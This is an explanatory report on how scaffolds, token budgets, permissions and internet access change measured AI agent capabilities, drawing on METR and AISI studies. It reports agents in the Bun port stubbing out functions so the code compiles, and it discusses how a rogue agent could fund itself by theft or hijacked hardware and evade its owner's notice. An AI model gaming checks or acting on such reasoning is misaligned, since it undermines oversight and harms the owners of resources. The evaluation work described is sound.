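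The deployment context includes both the setting and the job. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps it select targets. The *Playbook* suggests treating critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as possible high-stakes settings. It advises deployers to consider how a failure could spread to connected systems, and to rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

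Deployers should ask whether the job requires each affordance, and then consider everything it would make possible. Access to cloud accounts and their credentials, for example, could let an agent assign itself more computing power or widen its own privileges. Permissions then limit what the agent may do with the affordances it needs. An agent might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post there. The *Playbook* recommends granting only the permissions the task requires, a long-standing principle in computer security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates the importance of the connected systems, the agent's access and its permissions.

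This approach addresses the last of the four conditions. A failed offline test is a much better guide to a deployment that actually keeps the agent offline. A company can also take this approach before researchers settle their disagreements about capability.

To consider every action that an affordance makes possible, a deployer needs some idea of what the agent could do with it. A weak agent might use a command line only to run a few programs, while a strong agent might use it to find credentials, write new tools and reach other machines. Granting only the affordances that the job requires does not exclude the most powerful ones, because a coding agent can hardly do its work without a command line.

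The *Playbook* acknowledges two further limits. Restrictions make an agent less useful, so companies will face economic and strategic pressure to loosen them as agents improve. Future systems might also get around the restrictions, by persuasion or on their own. The *Playbook* therefore calls for deployers to reassess their restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A more capable model can change the risk even if its settings stay the same.

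## How much does the scaffold change the result?

Evaluators often run a model in a simpler scaffold than the one its users have. If the users' scaffold is much better, the test underestimates what the deployed agent can do, even when both have the same network access and token budget. METR found no sign of a large gap like this on software tasks. But on other tasks, researchers have raised a model's score by 25 points or more by changing little besides the scaffold.

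### Four scaffolds, step by step

ReAct is the basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR's own scaffold, Triframe, adds several steps before each action. One subagent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions in parallel, and another group compares the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

Codex works much like ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, and it can start subagents at any point to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Both products give the model far more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list during long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their products for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one model family.

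Suppose a program crashes and the agent has to find out why. In ReAct or Codex, the model might run the program, read the error message and open the file it names. In Triframe, one subagent might propose running the program and another might propose reading its documentation, and the raters would choose between the two proposals. In Claude Code, the main agent might send a subagent to find every place where the faulty function appears, then continue from the subagent's summary.

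### METR's comparison of February 2026

In February 2026, METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, both commercial products, on its enlarged task suite. It compared them with its existing time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that, of METR's own two scaffolds, ReAct worked better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe worked better for GPT-5. METR changed the commercial products slightly, adding messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left and retrying requests that timed out.

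METR then read the transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, looking for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of an extra space or line break, and METR corrected those scores. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

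Triframe had a longer horizon than Codex in about 85% of bootstrap samples, which is weak evidence that it was better. Each sample imitates a repeat of the experiment by resampling the tasks, as in METR's confidence intervals, so that some appear several times and others drop out, and then recalculating both horizons. A share near 50% would mean that the data favour neither scaffold. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if one scaffold leads in more than 97.5% of samples.

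These shares don't give the size of the difference. Suppose the data could determine the ratio between two horizons only to within a factor of two in either direction. A share of 50.7% would then be compatible with Claude Code halving Opus 4.5's horizon or doubling it. A share of 14.5% would suggest that Codex shortened GPT-5's horizon by about 31%, with a plausible range from 66% shorter to 38% longer. A doubling is a substantial effect, equal to about 15 more successes per hundred attempts at tasks near the original horizon on the curve in the first worked example on time horizons. "No significant difference" means only that the test did not detect one, and METR's conclusion that the products don't make a *huge* difference for these two models is suitably modest.

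The token budget might have caused the products' unimpressive results. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million in every scaffold, and the products might have needed more tokens than METR's scaffolds did. When METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, the curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR therefore measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

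METR lists two other limitations. GPT-5-Codex, which was made for Codex, might use that scaffold much better than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts that it would more than double the horizon. METR's adaptations of the products were somewhat rough, and a prompt that discouraged giving up early might have helped moderately. Earlier experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in Claude Code, and with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, had not shown major improvements either.

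The transcripts suggest ways the products' design may have hurt performance. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the to-do list made the model less likely to return to earlier steps.

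### CORE-Bench and GAIA

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code from a published scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models in standard scaffolds, first reported a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried the model in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 78%, and to 95% after the team corrected the grading.

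Only the first step, a gain of 36 points, measures the scaffold's effect. The other 17 points came mainly from accepting correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected, for instance over tiny rounding differences. The team also removed a task that depended on a dataset no longer online. Some of CORE-Agent's failures may have been grading errors too, so subtracting 42% from 95% would not give the scaffold's effect.

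Under the original grading, the team compared the two scaffolds on four models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Each of these scores comes from one run of 45 tasks, so one task is worth about two points. The 9-point loss for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance, but the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is too large for that. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain either. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and $153 and $169 for the two runs in which the model scored 42%.

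*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA's questions require a general assistant to research the web, read files and reason through several steps. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. The comparison used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

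The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs stopped by a software fault, most of which were in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The real effect probably lies between the two figures, because the first is based on the stopped runs going as well as the rest and the second on all of them failing. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points.

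Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, once the stopped runs were left out. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 was at least as sensitive to the scaffold as the smaller Claude models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that this sensitivity will disappear as models improve.

The 28-point figure is a poor estimate for deployed agents because part of the gap may come from the tools. The ReAct version had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them better isolates the scaffold's effect. In that comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse on the easier questions when it had to write the whole plan first.

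Starace also ran the models with their reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes the model plan may partly replace that reasoning, and would then help less when reasoning is on.

### What subagents add

OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) recommends subagents for complex tasks that can be split into parallel parts. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting uses four agents by default.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without this setting. The last column below shows each gain as the share of the single agent's failures that it removed.

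| Test | One agent | With subagents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

Gains of 2 to 3 points are modest, and scores can differ by that much for other reasons. For Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists a score of 78.9% from OpenAI and 82.7% from Anthropic. The subagents also used more tokens in total, so the figures don't show whether the gain came from dividing the work or from the extra computing. The subagents finished sooner, which could matter for an agent with limited time.

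Four agents clearly do worse than four independent attempts with a perfect judge to pick the winner. If every task on SEC-Bench Pro had the same 71.2% chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed on about 99% of tasks, whereas the subagents reached 74.3%. They may have divided the work instead of repeating it, failed on the same hard tasks, or produced good answers that the primary agent didn't recognise.

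The benefit also depends on the model. In Starace's experiment, the planner, actor and rater clearly improved Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 on the harder questions, but the gains for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. We can't infer much from any of these results about a Claude Code workflow, which can use up to 1,000 agents.

### Comparisons on newer models

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the closest test of whether METR's finding holds for models from the second half of 2026. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks that required fixing real software projects. Mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as ReAct. It gives the model a command line and no help with managing its context, and its instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

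Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model solved at least 93% of those tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement, but it also did no better in Claude Code on the hardest tasks, where there was more room.

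Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything. On the hard tasks, this typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. A reader who saw only one run in each scaffold could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the scaffold. With 45 tasks, even a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

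Scores did differ between scaffolds for some models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue after a response reached the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, so the best scaffold for one model can be the worst for another.

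Results on longer tasks are similar. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave agents 36 AI research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They compared Claude Code, OpenCode and each developer's own scaffold on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, scoring results from 0 to 1. A model's best result in three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Average results varied more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so the scaffold mainly affected how reliably the models reached their best performance. The scaffold therefore matters less for an agent that can fail safely and try again.

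The main exception is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Its standard scaffold is deliberately minimal so that all models face the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew too long, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

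The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in a scaffold that retained reasoning and used compaction. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The second scaffold was also cheaper at every setting.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the minimal scaffold gives a fairer comparison between companies. An evaluator who wants to know what a deployed agent could do needs the higher score. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them leaves out features that ordinary users' agents have.

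### What reconciles the findings

The size of the difference depends most on the quality of the weaker scaffold. Several of the large differences occur when one scaffold stops the model from using its abilities, for example by deleting its reasoning or cutting off its response. Liu and Han cite an extreme case from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), where one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. METR guards against such faults with trial runs on practice tasks. A simple scaffold can work as well as an elaborate one if it keeps everything the model needs.

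Tuning a model to its own company's product may explain part of the CORE-Bench result. The leaderboard team suggests that the Claude 4.5 models were better adapted to Claude Code, though it also suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder stronger models. The results for Opus 5.5 show that such tuning doesn't reliably give the product an advantage. In the pharmacology tasks of *TxBench-PP* (2026), a minimal three-tool scaffold beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with Claude models and Codex by 5.5 points with GPT models.

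A company can also train a model to rely on particular features instead of a whole product. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with retained reasoning, compaction and subagents. Outside evaluators can use all three through OpenAI's API, so they can give the model much of what it was trained with, even without Codex.

METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex did not do better because their makers designed them mostly for work with a human user. Feedback does help coding agents. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models chains of 20 coding requests, with each request building on the last (*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 2026). The agents completed 51% of the chains on average when they worked alone, and 59% when they were told after each failed request that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. An autonomous test leaves out this benefit, which is correct for an agent acting on its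 own, because nobody would be there to send the message.

The scaffold's effect depends on the type of task, because different tasks require different features. For most software repairs, a model can reread the files and run the program again, so it loses little if the scaffold doesn't retain something. But in an unfamiliar game, much of what the agent has learned exists only in its own reasoning. Improvements to a scaffold can also be specific to one type of task. Li and colleagues had a model revise Claude Code's instructions and automatic checks over four rounds, using three system optimisation tasks. The changes raised average scores by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but brought no clear gain on other kinds of task.

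METR's result therefore supports only a narrow conclusion about newer models, that a well-maintained simple scaffold probably comes close to the commercial ones on self-contained software tasks. The evidence is better for Claude than for OpenAI's latest models, which Liu and Han did not test. METR would also find it hard to repeat its comparison, since it could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon robustly even in ReAct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes a new Codex feature that lets the model keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text. This could help most on tasks longer than those METR used.

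## How much do longer runs and larger token budgets add?

A token limit changes a test result only if it stops a run that would have succeeded with more tokens. An agent gains nothing from a limit of 10 million tokens if it finishes the task within 1 million or would still be stuck after a billion. In hacking tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, but on one software test, nearly doubling an already large budget added almost nothing.

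### How to read a budget curve

Evaluators can often tell whether a limit mattered from runs they already have. They note how many tokens each successful run had used when it reached the answer, and plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each point. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve as

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t).$$

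*N* is the number of runs, *s* is a run's final score (1 for success, 0 for failure on most tests), and *κ* is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The term **1** equals one from that point on and zero before it.

To judge whether the curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit *T* with the score at half the limit:

$$g=\frac{S(T)-S(T/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

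They treat the curve as flat if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an agent has solved 50% of tasks by 5 million tokens and 53% by the limit of 10 million. Then *g* is about 10 points, so the curve is still rising and 53% is a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of actions, a timeout or poor context management can also flatten it. A missing affordance can do the same, as with the offline agent in the earlier worked example, which could not get past its download with any number of tokens. A flat curve therefore shows that more tokens would not have helped in that setup, but a network connection or a better scaffold might still have helped a lot.

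The first half of a long run is also an imperfect substitute for a short run. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) says that a worker who expects to have a week will use a different strategy from one who expects to have a day. McFadyen and colleagues also score each run by its best answer, although a user would normally receive the last one. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

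### METR's limits

METR once gave agents 2 million tokens per attempt. In a 2025 comment, METR staff member Sato said METR had chosen this limit as "high enough to not be a bottleneck" because agents seemed to plateau early. Sato added that the choice was possibly outdated. The limit was probably reasonable for the models of the time. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many earlier models lost track of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long periods, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost.

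In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit until then. The sixteenfold increase overstates how much further the agent could get, because OpenAI's interface for the model had no option to request several responses at once, and METR's scaffold therefore used more tokens for each action. The model made productive use of its budget, but the gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest, and METR judged that none of the models it had plotted was likely to benefit from a higher limit. Some of the curves jump just before the end because the scaffold reminds agents to submit their work when they have almost run out of tokens, so the jumps are not a sign that the agents needed more.

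Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code likewise barely changed when METR raised the token limit to 32 million. So the token budget doesn't seem to have lowered late-2025 agents' results much on METR's software tasks.

Faults in the tasks had a clearer effect. METR read many of the failed runs of an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as it had done for GPT-5, and found that some failures were spurious because the tasks were ambiguous or assumed affordances that the agent didn't have. When METR excluded seven problematic tasks, the model's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

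METR calls this procedure highly biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs, so a task that was too easy by mistake would have stayed in. METR also doesn't say how many of the seven tasks lacked an affordance and how many were unclear, so the 28% can't be used to estimate the effect of missing affordances. The result does show that an evaluator can provide ample tokens and still record failures that the test itself caused.

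### AISI's hacking tests

AISI found that the budget had much larger effects. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Models released in November 2025 made better use of these budgets than earlier models, and could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI compacted the agents' context so that they could keep working. Without compaction or something similar, an agent may fill its context long before it uses up its tokens, and a higher limit would then add nothing.

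Those tasks mostly tested single skills. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs each for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Several older models had five runs at that limit.

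AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The last column below also draws on an analysis of the curves' shape by McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks | Still improving at 100 million tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | None | No |
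| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | None | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

No model completed the range with a budget under 30 million tokens. A test with METR's old limit would have recorded no complete attacks, even by a model that succeeds in most attempts when it has enough tokens.

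The two curves are probably flat for opposite reasons. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newer Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps and had little room to improve. Mythos Preview's failed runs seem to have been stuck, so a fresh start might help more than extra tokens. If two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 84% of the time.

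A curve can count as "rising" because of a single late step, since McFadyen and colleagues used only five runs per model. One more completed step in one run raises the average by 0.6 percentage points, and if that step comes after 50 million tokens, it alone brings *g* to about 2 points, which is above their threshold. The flat curves are more informative than they look, because they mean that no run completed another step in its last 50 million tokens.

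The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real network's owner might notice an intruder long before it had used 100 million tokens.

### Why AISI still uses a small budget

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their time horizons on narrower hacking tasks, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without a limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes results comparable from year to year. The resulting horizon is useful for tracking progress, but it is a poor basis for a safety argument about an agent with a bigger budget.

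AISI estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens would lengthen the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI's time horizons double every 67 to 91 days at the small budget and every 40 to 50 days at the large one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a test with a fixed small budget misses more of their ability with each generation.

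### Why the effect differs between tasks

Long tasks generally need more tokens. For 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens an agent used in a successful run with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and AISI expects a week-long task to take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tasks determine a strong agent's time horizon.

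Some long tasks can be completed with relatively few tokens. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's hacking tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens each. An evaluator therefore can't determine the right budget from a task's length, and has to check how the success rate changes as the budget increases.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two effects that budget curves combine. A task with many steps uses many tokens even if every step is easy. Extra tokens can also help an agent complete a step it had failed, by letting it reason further or try again. In a reply, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated by eye that, at low budgets, some models' horizons grow as the fifth power of the compute they use, or faster. At that rate, doubling a low budget would multiply the horizon by 32. AISI's twentyfold budget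 increase brought only a sevenfold gain, which suggests that 2.5 million tokens was already past the steepest part of the curve for the models it tested.

Results on other subjects vary just as much. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five non-hacking tests with budgets well above the usual and averaged the gains.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
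|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are similarly small, but the budgets grew by different factors. The SWE-Bench Pro gain works out at about 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, so the curve is nearly flat. On TerminalBench, the gain works out at about 9 points per tenfold increase, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The TerminalBench gain was small mainly because the budget increase was small.

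AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. McFadyen and colleagues found support for this when they let models submit many answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points if the model learned after each one whether it was right, and 9 points without this feedback. AISI's hacking agents also learned when they had succeeded. An agent acting alone rarely has a grader to tell it whether it is right, although an agent breaking into a system can usually tell whether it has got in.

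The size of the budget can determine whether agents or human experts appear more capable. METR cites its 2024 RE-Bench study, which tested both, as showing that agents lead when both have small budgets but humans overtake them when both have larger ones, because the agents' scores level off sooner. Those agents are now very old, and the pattern may be weakening, since newer models keep improving for longer as budgets grow.

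### Porting Bun in 11 days

The longest deployed projects use far more tokens than any of these tests. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 agents at a time. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

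The work was a series of about 50 Claude Code workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. Later workflows collected about 16,000 compiler errors and divided them among the agents, then did the same with failing tests.

The agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new input, wrote 690 million, and reread 72 billion from a cache. Excluding the cached text, this is about 200 times METR's limit of 32 million tokens per attempt. The project shows that a large group of agents can use billions of tokens to build a working program under the right conditions.

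The conditions were unusually good. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and it was written in a language that did not depend on Zig, so the agents could use it to measure their progress at any time. They could also answer nearly every question about what the new program should do by checking the old one. An agent building something new, or setting up a business to pay for its servers, would have neither an existing test suite nor an old program to consult.

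Sumner also steered the work throughout. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the method on three files. Within about two minutes of the full run starting, agents sharing a folder began to undo one another's work, and Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, agents told to get the program to compile replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins, until a change to the instructions stopped them. Without a supervisor, the agents might have carried on with an empty program that compiled.

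The port also doesn't show that Claude has a time horizon of three working years. Much of the work was translating 1,448 files, which METR would count as many short tasks. Making the parts work together was harder to divide into short tasks, but Sumner's account doesn't show how long a task a single agent could have completed.

Sumner has an interest in the port's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He discloses this and is candid about the false starts and the 19 known faults that the new version introduced, all since fixed. But people seldom write at length about projects they abandoned, so nobody can work out a success rate from accounts like this one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which suggests that few users would get the same result just by using the same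 token budget.

### What an agent acting alone could afford

The Bun port cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic's staff could spend that on an experiment, but an agent with no backer would have to earn the money, steal it or find computers it didn't need to pay for.

Smaller operations are cheap. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI also reports that, in another project, a model found a five-step attack on a real platform for less than £150 in tokens. An agent with a saved payment card or access to a company's account could pay for many attempts of this size, and the owner might not notice the charges.

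Costs rise quickly when an agent needs a high chance of success. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 55% would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion per attempt. At AISI's average cost per token, each attempt would then cost about $250 instead of $10.

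An agent that can fail safely may use fewer tokens by making many short attempts instead of long ones. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's example, short attempts use 40 million tokens per success (2 million per attempt divided by a 5% success rate), while long ones use 167 million. Short attempts would therefore need about a quarter as many tokens per success, provided that every task has the same chance of success.

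Real tasks rarely meet that condition. The 5% may all be easy tasks, and no number of 2-million-token attempts will complete an attack that needs 30 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a computer it gradually changes. Replication is a task of this kind.

Even one attempt at work that would take a person weeks could be expensive. If the task needs a few billion tokens, it would cost hundreds of dollars at the per-token price of AISI's hacking runs and several thousand at the average price of the Bun port. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, so cost will probably become less of a limit.

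An agent running on hijacked hardware is limited by time rather than money. If its machine can process 1,000 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing, a billion tokens would take more than 11 days, and the machine's owner could discover the agent in that time. More machines would reduce the time if the agent could divide the work, but it would have to hijack them first.

Evaluators face the same prices. Running a project the size of the Bun port six times, as METR does with its tasks, would cost about $1 million. Even a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges took 122 runs. *Optimal stopping* describes a tool AISI has released that ends an evaluation once the estimates are precise or stable enough. AISI is also working on ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs. Until such predictions are reliable, evaluators will have the least evidence about the longest and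 most expensive tasks.

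## What does internet access change?

An internet connection can raise an agent's score only if the task calls for something outside the test environment. A single connection can supply five kinds of affordance:

- information, such as documentation, research papers and other people's solutions
- software, including programs, code libraries and the weights of public models
- outside services, such as email, cloud computers and payment systems
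- other people, whom the agent can ask, hire or deceive
- other agents, which may share what they have found or leave accounts behind

Evaluators can provide some parts of internet access without others. A saved copy of the web gives an agent information but no way to contact anyone, and a local store of approved programs gives it software but no email account. Approved-domain lists similarly give cloud coding agents only partial access. "Internet access" can therefore mean very different things in different test reports.

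### Comparisons with and without a connection

Few researchers have run the same agent on the same tasks both online and offline, and the best experiment of this kind covers only access to information. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted every task eight times with web search and eight times without, for a total of 2,080 runs. The agents with search could read a copy of the web from 1 October 2026 but could not download software, code or data.

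Access to search raised the average reward by 0.003 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is the estimated best achievable result. However, agents used the search tool in only 13% of the runs that offered it, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of offering a tool that agents didn't use. If access made no difference in the runs without a search, its whole effect came from the 13% where agents used it. Dividing the interval by 0.13 gives about −0.08 to 0.14 for those runs, and a gain of 0.14 would be substantial.

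Cole and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on five of the tasks, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. This time the agents searched in 79 of 80 runs. They scored the same as agents given a similar instruction but no web access, with an interval of ±0.035 on the difference.

The transcripts suggest that this is because agents often already knew the relevant method. Of the 180 ideas that they found online and used, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Search mostly supplied small facts about the software they were working with. In one run, Opus 5.5 had already planned its approach when it looked up the exact wording of an instruction, and it had a faster program nine minutes later.

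The result is good evidence that reading the web adds little to what strong models can do on hard engineering problems. It may not hold for easier problems, because Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if adapting public work still left substantial engineering to do. It also doesn't apply to tasks that require a download, such as installing a language model, because the agent needs the files however much it knows about installing them.

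In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary digital work, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 25 tasks in Codex with search only, and the same 25 with control of a computer, which let it sort, filter and change settings on web pages. It passed eight tasks (32%) in each condition. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

Coding agents may also have internet access but rarely use it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), web access made up less than 1% of the agents' tool calls on software repairs. Access can still be important, because a single download can determine whether a run succeeds.

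None of these three experiments compared agents with and without outside accounts, money or people to contact. Replication may require all of these, and how much an internet connection adds to it is still unmeasured.

### When the answer is online

Internet access raises scores most clearly when the solution is already public. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests whether agents can program the behaviour of video games, and some of its tasks come from public projects. The researchers ran five combinations of model and scaffold on these tasks, both online and offline. Four of the five found the original source code, and all four solved more tasks online. If access had no effect, all four would still improve by chance one time in 16, but the researchers also read some of the transcripts and found agents reusing the published code directly.

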